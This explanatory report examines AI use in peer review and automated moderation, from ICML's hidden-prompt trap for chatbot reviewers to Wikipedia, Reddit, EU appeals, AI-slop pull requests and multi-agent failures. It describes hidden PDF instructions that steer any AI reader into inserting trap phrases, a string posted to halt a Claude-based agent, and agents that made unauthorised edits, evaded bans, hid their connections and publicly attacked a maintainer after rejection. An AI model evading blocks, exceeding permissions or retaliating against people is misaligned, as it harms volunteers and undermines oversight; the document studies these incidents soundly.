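ICML banned AI in reviewing in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, its organisers surveyed past reviewers and found them split. In the second survey, which had only 74 responses, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) therefore announced two policies. The conservative one prohibited AI at every stage. The permissive one let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could require the conservative policy for their paper if those of them who also reviewed were willing to follow it. The organisers did not assign the conservative policy to any reviewer who had asked for the permissive one.

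To catch reviewers who used chatbots, the organisers then added an instruction to each PDF, invisible to human readers, for any AI that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each paper's two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. If a reviewer uploaded the paper to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, both phrases would usually appear.

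The random draw protects honest reviewers. An ordinary detector looks for a style, so it may repeatedly accuse a person who naturally writes like a chatbot. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), the source of ICML's method, avoids this by making the risk depend on the organisers' draw and not on anyone's writing. Suppose that every honest review contained ten phrases from the dictionary. The chance that both phrases drawn for a review's paper are among its ten is about (10/170,000)², or 1 in 289 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 5,000. ICML's own calculation gave 1 in 10,000. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

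*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al.) reports that the trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers deleted those reviews. They removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Of the 506, 398 were reviewing as the nominated author of a submission, and ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections also penalised co-authors, who may have known nothing about the review.

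The method misses anyone who takes a little care. A reviewer can delete the odd phrases, paraphrase the answer, or find the instruction and remove it. Some models ignore the instruction, but most followed it more than 80% of the time in ICML's tests. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. It caught about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, but *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey admitted using AI, and that Pangram classed only about half of a sample of reviews of the papers under the ban as human-written. The survey counts people rather than reviews and may include minor uses, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but most violations clearly went undetected.

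The ban still had some effect. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers who were happy with either policy to one of the two. Pangram classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. In a separate comparison, they randomly put a tenth of the papers whose authors allowed AI under the ban. Acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) and average scores were almost identical.

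The trial couldn't have detected a small bias, so this result doesn't show that AI use is harmless. If AI-written reviews give scores 0.3 points higher, as they did at ICLR, a 13-percentage-point change in their share would shift the average score by only about 0.04 points. The trial's comparison of reviewers had a margin of error of about 0.07 points, on a shorter scale than ICLR's.

NeurIPS, another large conference, drew protests later in 2026 when it used the hidden instructions to stop reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer objects to "a trap that presumes bad faith", because reviewing depends on trust. Auer found an instruction after converting a paper to a Word document, assumed the authors had planted it, and at first marked the paper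 for rejection. Other reviewers may have done the same without discovering their mistake. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that won't solve peer review's larger problems and puts too much blame on reviewers.

Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, replies that the method is "viable and feasible" and that researchers gave it overwhelming support because they were tired of reviewers who pasted AI text without any effort. That support doesn't address Auer's complaint about innocent authors, though NeurIPS has been telling reviewers who notice the instructions not to penalise the paper.

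ICML's calculation of the risk to honest reviewers doesn't apply to NeurIPS if NeurIPS used a few fixed phrases. Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed, and the phrases The Transmitter quotes include "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write.

### Which criteria survive being learned

Human and AI reviewers both rely on signs that usually accompany good work, such as a clear account of the contribution. An author can't ask a human reviewer to score dozens of drafts before the deadline, but can have an AI reviewer do it for about a dollar, using a similar model if the conference's own is secret, and keep the version that scores best. If many authors do this, high scores become weaker evidence of good research, and anyone who submits a paper without tuning it this way is at a disadvantage. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that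 a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

The rewriting studies show that authors can easily revise papers to suit automated reviewers, but they don't measure how many do. Many authors already get AI feedback openly. Before the 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors comments from a Google tool, which reviewed about 4,500 papers. Such feedback can help an author improve a paper by fixing a faulty proof, but it can also lead an author to rephrase a claim until the tool no longer flags it, which doesn't necessarily improve the paper.

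A criterion is harder to game when doing the work properly is the easiest way to meet it. If a reviewer runs the code and it doesn't produce the number in the paper, rewriting the abstract won't help. The same goes for repeating an experiment, checking a proof line by line or looking up whether a cited paper exists. Baumann and colleagues think automation suits tasks like looking up references, because a person can quickly confirm the result.

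Authors can cheat on these checks as well. A program can print the expected number, so the reviewer should run it on data the author hasn't seen. Repeating an experiment may also take the receiver as much work as running it the first time, while the sender could have made up the result with almost none. And a reproducible result can still be unimportant, and importance was what AAAI's system judged worst.

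Automated checks also wrongly flag honest work. Baumann and colleagues cite false alarm rates as high as 35% for tools that look for errors in papers, so a person should probably confirm a reported error before it counts against an author.

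## Wrong rejections: lessons from automated moderation

A receiver can't tell from a filter's false alarm rate alone how many of its rejections are mistakes, because that also depends on how many of the submissions were worthwhile.

Suppose a project gets 1,000 submissions, of which 10% are worthwhile. Its filter rejects 95% of the worthless submissions and 5% of the worthwhile ones. That is 855 of the 900 worthless submissions and 5 of the 100 worthwhile ones, so about 0.6% of the 860 rejections are wrong.

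Let g be the share of submissions that are worthwhile, e the share of those that the filter rejects, and d the share of worthless submissions that it catches. The share of rejections that are wrong is

g·e / [g·e + (1 − g)·d]

The table keeps e at 5% and d at 95% and changes only g.

| Worthwhile submissions | Worthless ones rejected | Worthwhile ones rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
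|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 80% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |

The filter judges 95% of submissions correctly in every row. If a project installed it during a flood of junk and kept it while senders' models improved, the project would reject more and more good work, even though the filter's accuracy stayed the same.

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of contributors. Suppose 20 of the 100 worthwhile submissions came from newcomers, including all five that the filter wrongly rejected. The filter would then have rejected 25% of the newcomers' worthwhile submissions and none of the regular contributors'.

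### Choosing the error rate first

Wikipedia's volunteers have dealt with this trade-off since 2010, when they began testing ClueBot NG, a program that finds and reverses vandalism, usually within seconds. According to its operators' page, *User:ClueBot NG*, older bots followed handwritten rules and caught only 5 to 10% of vandalism. ClueBot NG counts words much as Graham's spam filter did. It feeds the results and other statistics about each edit into a neural network, which gives the edit a score between 0 and 1.

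The operators first choose what share of constructive edits the bot may wrongly reverse. The software then uses examples it wasn't trained on to find the score above which it can reverse edits without exceeding that share. The operators accept whatever share of vandalism this catches. When they allowed an error rate of 0.25%, the bot caught about 55% of vandalism. They later lowered the rate to 0.1%, and the bot caught about 40%. They could instead have maximised overall accuracy, which would be above 90%, but that would treat wrongly reversing a volunteer's work as no worse than missing a piece of vandalism.

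Even at a rate of 0.1%, a noticeable share of the bot's reversals can be mistakes. If 5% of edits were vandalism, then for every 10,000 edits the bot would correctly reverse 200 and wrongly reverse about 10, or one reversal in 22. At the old setting, one in 13 would be wrong. Actual results should be better, because the bot applies more rules before it acts. It does not reverse edits by trusted editors or by anyone with many edits and few warnings. It also usually reverses the same person on the same page only once a day, which should help prevent it and other bots from repeatedly reversing each other.

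These exemptions do little for newcomers. Suppose newcomers make a tenth of all constructive edits but half of those that the bot wrongly flags. Exempting everyone else would halve the overall error rate to 0.05%, but a newcomer's constructive edit would still have a 0.5% chance of being reversed. In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a record of the bot's trial, one participant called it discouraging to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeal.

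A maintainer who copied ClueBot NG's settings would have to read many more submissions. In the example of 1,000 submissions with 100 worthwhile ones, a filter with an error rate of 0.1% and a catch rate of 40% would reject 360 worthless submissions and almost no worthwhile ones. That would leave 640 to read instead of 140. At half an hour each, the maintainer would spend 250 extra hours to save five good submissions from rejection, or 50 hours each. Wikipedia can tolerate a filter that misses more than half of its vandalism because thousands of other people can see and undo it. Most software projects have only a few people who can judge the submissions that get past the filter.

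### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written articles

Vandalism is often obvious to a human reader, but an AI-written article can look respectable and cite sources that don't support it. Wikipedia editors usually discuss a proposed deletion for seven days. In August 2025 they agreed to let administrators skip the discussion when an article showed clear signs that nobody had checked a chatbot's output. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* lists leftover phrases such as "Here is your article about" as one such sign. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that editors made the change so they could delete bogus content as quickly as people can generate it.

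A rule like this should produce few wrong rejections, because anyone who leaves that phrase in an article probably hasn't read the article. Like ICML's hidden phrases, the rule catches only careless people.

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, with a few exceptions. Editors can still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that administrators had been receiving more and more complaints about AI, and that editors were being overwhelmed. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the ban and most strongly supported it.

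Wikipedia's ban depends on how someone produced the text, which other editors can't see. According to a passage of the policy quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), some people write like language models. Editors therefore need more evidence than style to punish someone, such as whether the text meets Wikipedia's standards and what else the person has recently edited.

Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing cites research in which heavy users of language models could tell whether an article was AI-generated about 90% of the time. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably falsely accused one editor. That is right only if about half of the pages they check are AI-written. If only one in twenty pages were AI-written, and the expert was equally good at recognising human and AI writing, about two in three accusations would be false. The share of false accusations will be lower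 if experts check only pages that already look suspicious.

By June 2026, editors could also remove some material without examining it. Under the guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, once editors establish that someone has a history of using AI, they may reverse that person's edits from the same period if the edits fit the same pattern. They may also propose deleting pages that the person wrote almost alone, and an administrator can delete such a page if nobody objects within five days. The guideline sets other conditions, such as giving a blocked editor time to appeal.

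Anyone can restore the material, but only after checking all of it against its sources and taking responsibility for it. This moves the work of judging the text from the people who remove AI-written text to the people who want to keep it. That seems fair when the original writer checked nothing. But a sound paragraph will disappear along with the bad ones unless someone is willing to spend an hour checking it, and the guideline sets no limit on how often this may happen.

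Wikipedia has required humans to approve and supervise bots since long before language models, but an agent can get around this by opening an ordinary account. AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* reports that Jimmy Wales would let agents alert editors to news they might miss but not edit articles directly. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October that agents from OpenAI had made unauthorised edits to wikis run by Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia.

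Bans on agents have met similar trouble elsewhere. The chat network Libera.Chat forbids bots from joining a channel without its operators' permission, and its rules in effect exclude OpenClaw and a similar agent called Hermes. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept running both agents there. Several had written to the staff and seemed to think the policy didn't apply to their software.

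### What larger platforms report

Reddit, a collection of discussion forums called subreddits, relies on volunteer moderators and a program called AutoModerator, which applies rules the moderators write. In the archive used for *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), the average number of removed comments per subreddit was below 0.03 a year from 2011 to 2014. It jumped to 197 in 2015, when AutoModerator arrived, and later peaked at 845. The total number of comments didn't jump similarly, so the researchers conclude that automation let moderators enforce rules they had struggled to apply. Some of the jump may come from better records, though, since moderators surely removed more comments before 2015 than the archive shows.

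Removing more content doesn't necessarily make moderation more accurate. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) trained a classifier, a program that sorts comments, for each of 60 subreddits, using that subreddit's moderation decisions. It then tested each classifier on 50 made-up comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them. Sixteen of the classifiers marked all 50 for removal. The artificial wording may have caused some of this, but the real data showed a similar pattern. In 16% of subreddits, more than 90% of the comments containing "mod" had disappeared.

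A filter that removed every comment with that word would therefore agree with the moderators of those subreddits more than 90% of the time, but it would also remove every harmless comment that used the word. A maintainer who trains an agent on past rejections could have the same problem, because the agent may learn to reject submissions that have short descriptions or come from new accounts, without learning what was wrong with the code.

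People can also have good reasons for using an account with no history. On Reddit, some use temporary accounts to write about things they don't want linked to their names. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) examined 48 removals of posts and comments from such accounts, 22 of them by bots, and found that some of the removed items broke no rule. The sample is tiny, and only one researcher judged it.

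Automated removal also has benefits. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments, comparing those that scored just above the system's threshold for acting with those just below it. In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people. People whose comments Facebook deleted also broke fewer rules afterwards. They commented less too, but for a shorter time.

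The system is least sure about comments near the cut-off, so some of the deletions in the comparison were probably wrong. It is encouraging that the deletions didn't drive people away for long. One of the researchers worked at Meta, which owns Facebook. But people have friends on Facebook and a reason to go back, while someone whose first pull request disappears may have no further reason to deal with the project.

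The European Union has the largest body of data on appeals. Its Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove their content or suspend their account, first with the platform and then with an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates from the largest platforms' reports that 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints (39%) led to reversals in the second half of 2025. The rate was 46% at TikTok, 10% at YouTube and 94% at the online shop SHEIN.

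A platform can have a reversal rate this high even if few of its removals are wrong. Suppose it removes a million posts, 10,000 of them (1%) by mistake. If people appeal half of the mistaken removals and 1% of the correct ones, the platform gets 5,000 justified appeals and 9,900 unjustified ones. It would reverse 34% of the appealed decisions. The other 5,000 mistakes would stand because nobody appealed them.

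The reversal figures also combine decisions by people and by software. The European Commission says the law requires platforms to publish the error rates of their automated systems. But platforms measure these rates themselves, and *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites earlier research that found significant inconsistencies between social media platforms' reports and the decisions they had filed in the EU's public database.

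Independent bodies find against platforms more often. According to Maynard, users won 85% of the 7,770 cases that these bodies decided in the second half of 2025. There was only about one such dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided, and people who go that far probably have unusually strong cases. Missing evidence may also explain some of the platforms' losses. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms can't or won't provide the content needed to review the decision.

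### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Software projects have no comparable system for reporting errors, but *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) shows how maintainers reject work they consider "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated material. It searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or label, because maintainers often rename or label submissions they want to reject. After a manual check removed 173 false matches, 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories remained. The number opened per month rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026 and stayed close to that level through July.

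Maintainers merged only 11 of them, or 0.6%. They usually closed the others quickly, in a median of about six and a half hours, though the average was more than three days. Raskin and colleagues compare this with a study from before AI coding tools, in which projects merged about 85% of pull requests. The typical pull request in both studies had one commit (a saved set of changes) and two changed files, so size alone wouldn't separate slop from ordinary contributions.

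The low merge rate doesn't show that the label was right, because the people who applied it usually also decided whether to merge. Nobody independently tested the rejected code. Maintainers closed 12 of the pull requests because others included some or all of their changes, so at least a few pull requests labelled as slop contained something useful. Only 4.1% of authors protested, which may mean most agreed, didn't care or had already left.

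Many pull request authors got no explanation. Raskin and colleagues write that this happened to most of the pull requests, but their table lists 439 cases, about a quarter of the 1,779 they could still examine. More than three-quarters of the 439 came from the two projects with the most slop, Hugging Face's Transformers, a machine-learning library, and Click, a Python tool. Maintainers of those projects gave no reason for almost half of the flagged pull requests, compared with about 10% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that maintainers stop explaining once they are tired, which fits this pattern. But two projects are too few to rule out a policy of not replying, and maintainers may have given reasons somewhere else.

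Other authors got explanations they could do little with. Maintainers rejected 117 pull requests, giving no reason except that they looked AI-generated, and bots rejected 54 for the same reason. By contrast, for 42 pull requests the author was told that the code failed to build, and for 64 that the fix didn't solve the problem. An author can check those claims and correct the code.

Only 13.9% of authors disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Some projects reject all AI-generated code, and others reject it only from new contributors. Where disclosure leads to automatic rejection, a newcomer who admits using AI has a worse chance of acceptance than one who lies. The study can't show how common this is, because it includes only pull requests that maintainers had already flagged. A project that asks about AI use should probably not decide on the answer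 alone.

### What this means for newcomers

Newcomers have the least evidence in their favour. Maintainers cited the author's profile as a reason for flagging or closing 82 of the pull requests, for example because a new account had opened several in a short time. On Transformers, a bot flags accounts partly for being new or for copying an unusual number of repositories within a day. Automated campaigns show these signs, but so does a student who has just joined GitHub and is exploring several projects.

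Using such signs to decide what a person reads first does less harm than using them to close submissions. A good pull request at the back of the queue may wait a month, but someone could still read it. Some projects also cap how many pull requests a newcomer can have open, which at least gives each newcomer the same chance of having their work read.

The project rarely finds out what it lost by wrongly rejecting someone. If one newcomer in 20 would have contributed for years, wrongly turning away 40 good newcomers would lose the project two long-term contributors on average, but maintainers would see only a shorter queue. Raskin and colleagues found flagged pull requests in just 76 of the 10,000 repositories, so most newcomers probably don't face this treatment yet. However, their search could have missed projects that reject AI-written work without using any of the terms they searched for.

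### Appeals as a second queue

An appeal gives the sender a way to correct a mistake, but agents can write appeals as cheaply as they write submissions. If people judge every appeal, the share of submissions that reaches a person is

q + (1 − q)·α

where q is the pass-through rate and α is the share of rejections that senders appeal. In the example with 1,000 submissions and 100 worthwhile ones, the filter passes 140 to a person. If only the five wrongly rejected senders appealed, people would judge 145. If agents appealed half of all rejections, people would judge 570. If agents appealed every rejection, people would be back to judging all 1,000, and the project would also have paid for the filter.

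A second agent could screen the appeals. If it were as accurate as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, it would forward only about 48 of the 860 appeals, including almost all of the five good ones. But two agents built on the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

YouTube's figures suggest how large the problem of unfounded appeals can become even without agents. Maynard counted 1.65 million suspensions for repeatedly filing clearly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, and YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them. YouTube decided about 7 million complaints in the same period. The figures don't show whether people or software wrote the complaints, or how often YouTube was wrong to suspend someone. Its low reversal rate could mean that its original decisions were good, that it got many frivolous appeals, or that it reviewed them harshly.

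Wikipedia has already had a complaint from an agent called TomWikiAssist, which was built with Claude and OpenClaw. In March 2026 it wrote several articles about AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated and asked about it, and the agent admitted it was an AI agent. One editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude stop responding, which worked, and another blocked the account.

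About a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what its purpose had been, and the agent returned to the one page it could still edit. Someone posted the string again, but it no longer worked, apparently because the agent's operator had changed the code. The agent then accused an editor of incivility and harassment, citing Wikipedia's rules, and asked others to file a formal complaint on its behalf. Wikipedia then removed the agent's access to that page too.

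A post on TomWikiAssist's blog complained that Wikipedia's block appeals "presuppose someone who can be reasoned with". Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* notes that a human operator had been involved in setting up the blog. The complaint is partly right. A volunteer who explains a decision to a person may gain a better contributor, but explaining it to an agent may achieve nothing if its operator isn't reading. Less than two weeks after volunteers first flagged TomWikiAssist, editors reported a second suspected agent, which ignored warnings and hid where it was connecting from.

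Making appeals harder would deter some agents, but it would also hurt people with a real grievance. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run online forums, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI-generated text. The editor calls the search for a remedy "bruising" and says two formal complaints failed. This is only one side of the dispute, but it shows that even an experienced contributor can find an appeal exhausting.

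A better requirement is one that honest senders can easily meet. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, has a bot that closes some pull requests because they appear to be AI-generated. The bot tells authors who are human and tested their change to add a screenshot or video. Anyone who tested the change can do that in a minute, though an agent could fake the screenshot.

A receiver can also look for mistakes without waiting for appeals, by having someone review a random sample of rejections. ClueBot NG's published figures come from a random sample of edits, each reviewed by at least two people. A maintainer who read 50 of the 860 rejections in the first row of the table would probably find no mistakes. If 80% of submissions were worthwhile, about nine of 50 rejections would be mistakes, so a maintainer who reviewed even a small sample each month would notice that the filter no longer suited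 the queue.

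## When automated systems mostly deal with each other

ClueBot NG, the program that reverses vandalism on Wikipedia, also posts requests for administrators to investigate suspected vandals. Another bot removes each request once an administrator has dealt with it. In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) counted 54,946 edits on the page for these requests in which one bot undid another's work. The bots were sharing a job, as their owners had planned, rather than in conflict.

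### Whether Wikipedia's bots were fighting

Geiger and Halfaker were answering a better-known paper, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues' *Even good bots fight* (2017), which treated such edits as signs of disagreement. *Even good bots fight* studied reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article, during the first ten years of 13 language editions of Wikipedia. Over that decade, the average bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people 3 times.

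Two bots often reverted each other about equally, typically with a month between reverts, and some pairs kept this up for years. Among people, one person usually did most of the reverting. These patterns are better evidence of disagreement between bots than the total number of reverts. Bots make far more edits than people do, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts, so the totals don't show that bots disagreed more. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even benevolent bots may end up in "continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

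Geiger and Halfaker collected reverts between bots in seven languages up to the end of 2016. To find out what the bots had been doing, they read discussion pages, the bots' applications for approval, and the short summaries that bots leave with their edits. Many of the reverts were repairs to links after people had renamed an article. In February 2009, for instance, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated an old link to match. Seven months later another editor took the spaces out, and DarknessBot changed the link back. Both bots ran the same code, and the revert in the edit history resulted from the editors' different views about the title.

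After studying such cases by hand, Geiger and Halfaker used more than 60 text patterns in the edit summaries to sort the rest. Link maintenance accounted for about 96% of the 561,936 reverts between bots in articles. They estimated that about 0.5%, and at most 4%, were real conflicts.

The two papers also counted reverts differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at each pair on each article separately. Suppose Xqbot updates DarknessBot's link on one page and DarknessBot updates Xqbot's on another. The first method counts this as one bot reverting the other back, while the second counts two separate reverts, neither of them returned. On English Wikipedia, 93% of the reverts between bots in articles were not returned on the same article.

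The later data also include 2013, when a new central database made millions of links between languages unnecessary. One approved bot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots from English Wikipedia in 20 days. Clean-ups like this raise the share of harmless reverts, so the 0.5% may be too low for the earlier decade. But Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintain links between languages, and Geiger and Halfaker found this work to be routine.

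Geiger and Halfaker's reading is more convincing because it explains what happened in individual cases. Both had long been Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they knew the site well but weren't neutral about how it was run. Yasseri, who co-wrote the original paper, repeats the conflict reading in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) without citing their reply.

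Some bots did fight. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of dead web pages to references, but a bug made it delete part of each reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II deleted the text again, and on one article they reverted each other 41 times in four days. CyberBot II still described the deletions as rescuing sources in its edit summaries, so sorting edits by their summaries can be misleading. Its developer fixed the bug soon after other editors complained. Another pair of bots changed the same links back and forth for two and a half years because one wrote them in a longer form. Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and settled every fight that Geiger and Halfaker found.

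So counting how often agents reject or undo each other's work isn't enough to tell whether they are in conflict. Wikipedia's bots were also much easier to govern than a flood of submissions from agents. Each bot needed approval for a defined task and had an owner whom others could contact, and any administrator could block it. A maintainer who receives a pull request from a new account may not know who runs the agent or whether anyone is reading its messages.

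### What reviewer bots tell coding agents

On GitHub, the closest equivalent is a bot that comments on an agent's pull request. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (April 2026), Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues analysed 7,416 comments that 29 reviewer bots left on 4,532 agent-written pull requests. They used GPT-5.1 to classify the comments and checked a sample of 200 by hand.

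About 14% of the comments were about bugs, 12% about testing and 12% about documentation. More than half fit none of the study's categories, mostly because they dealt with configuration. About a third told the author to make a specific change. Almost all were polite, but a few called some code "useless". On a scale of 1 to 10, the comments averaged 8.7 for conciseness but 6.9 for relevance to the code and 7.0 for clarity.

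The projects merged 67% of these pull requests, and which ones they merged had little to do with the quality of the comments. Fatima and colleagues found that acceptance had a rank correlation of 0.06 with conciseness and −0.09 with relevance, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no consistent relationship. The negative figure is odd, and it conflicts with the study's description elsewhere of relevance as favouring a merge. It may be negative because a comment about a real bug is highly relevant and also a good reason to reject the code.

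Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to merge, with a correlation of 0.19. Fatima and colleagues call the number of comments the "primary driver" of longer times, but that is too strong a claim for a correlation that accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the ranking of merge times. They also didn't adjust for the size of the change, and a large change would probably attract more comments and take longer anyway. Comments were less relevant on average when there were more of them (a correlation of −0.20), so a maintainer might reasonably limit how many a bot can post.

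The study doesn't show whether the coding agents acted on the comments, so it can't settle whether the two sides helped each other or just added text for people to read.

### Failures that maintainers have seen

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate in ways that harm others. The fight between CyberBot II and AnomieBOT was miscoordination, because their developers agreed about what both bots should do. A flood of agent submissions can also involve conflict, since a sender may want any change merged while the maintainer wants only good ones.

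Maintainers have reported several kinds of failure, all in exchanges that were only partly automated. It's still uncertain what would happen if no people took part.

AI tools can build on each other's mistakes. Steve Ruiz founded tldraw, which makes drawing software for developers and stopped taking outside code in January 2026. He had written commands for Claude Code that turned his hasty notes into issues. The analyst firm RedMonk reports that some of these issues were wrong, and that contributors gave them to their own AI tools, which produced low-effort pull requests based on the mistakes.

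Ruiz (2026) explains in *Stay away from my trash!* that tldraw already accepted AI-written code. The problem began with tldraw's own automation. An issue in the founder's name looks like something the project wants, so a contributor has little reason to question it. A reviewing agent that only checked whether the patch matched the issue would have approved the patch. Vercel's factory has some protection against this, because one agent tests whether a feature is really missing before another writes the code.

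**People approve changes because an agent approved them.** DataFusion had 500 open pull requests by mid-October 2026, up from about 300 in the summer. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) writes that maintainers increasingly approve changes "(seemingly) solely" because a coding agent has approved them, and that this makes the code worse. This is an impression, since Lamb can't see how carefully another maintainer read a change, but Lamb works with these maintainers and reads the code.

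Lamb now tries to look through approved pull requests before they are merged and asks for changes much more often. One change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 after several rounds of questions. In another case, contributors sent a series of small patches for the same part of the query planner. Each patch handled a new kind of query but introduced bugs that gave wrong results, so the maintainers stopped accepting them and began designing a general solution. An agent that judges each patch separately could easily miss a problem like this.

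Officially, a person still judges every submission in such a project, so the pass-through rate is 1. If the person only repeats the agent's verdict, the project uses that person's time but gets very little human judgement. An agent's approval is also weaker evidence when the same model wrote the code. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents running on one model gave their branch of a project the same name. Agents this similar may also make the same mistakes.

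**People relay replies they don't understand.** Like de Icaza, Lamb gets replies that appear to be copied from a chatbot. Lamb borrows the term "meat proxy" for someone who passes these replies on, and argues that this adds work without adding value. Asking an AI tool directly would get Lamb the answers sooner. Lamb learns little from these exchanges and doubts that the contributors learn anything either.

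A maintainer usually asks such questions to find out why someone wants the change, and the chatbot doesn't have that information unless the contributor has provided it. If the maintainer also used an agent to write the questions, the two agents could have a long and plausible discussion that neither person had followed. Lamb doesn't describe this happening, but the tools for it already exist.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, closed a pull request from an agent built with OpenClaw. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and alleged gatekeeping. It's uncertain how much the agent's operator was involved in the post. TomWikiAssist's complaints about Wikipedia's editors came a month later and were milder.

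These are two cases among millions of rejections, so retaliation is probably rare. Still, a volunteer who expects a public attack may hesitate to close the next pull request. A defending agent could close it instead, but an angry sender can still find out who runs the project.

### Teams in which nobody feels responsible

Controlled experiments can show more about causes than these cases do, though most study agents that are supposed to cooperate. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no program could meet both targets. Treatment cost $4,000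 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 a patient.

In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but only 1 and 5 points for two weaker models. Stronger models didn't always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

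Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered harmful results less often. When they did discover them, they were less likely to try to fix them. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

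The attempts to fix the teams provide better evidence. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best fix was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents.

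All the agents in the experiment were Claude models working for the same side, so the result applies most directly to a receiver's own chain of agents. A project that splits triage, coding and review among several agents should probably make one agent or a person responsible for whether the whole change is sound. This wouldn't work between a project and the strangers who send it code, because nobody can appoint a leader over both. Each side might still leave responsibility to the other if the sender relies on the reviewer to find mistakes and the reviewer relies on the sender's tests, but the experiment didn't study this.

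### Many agents, each with its own user

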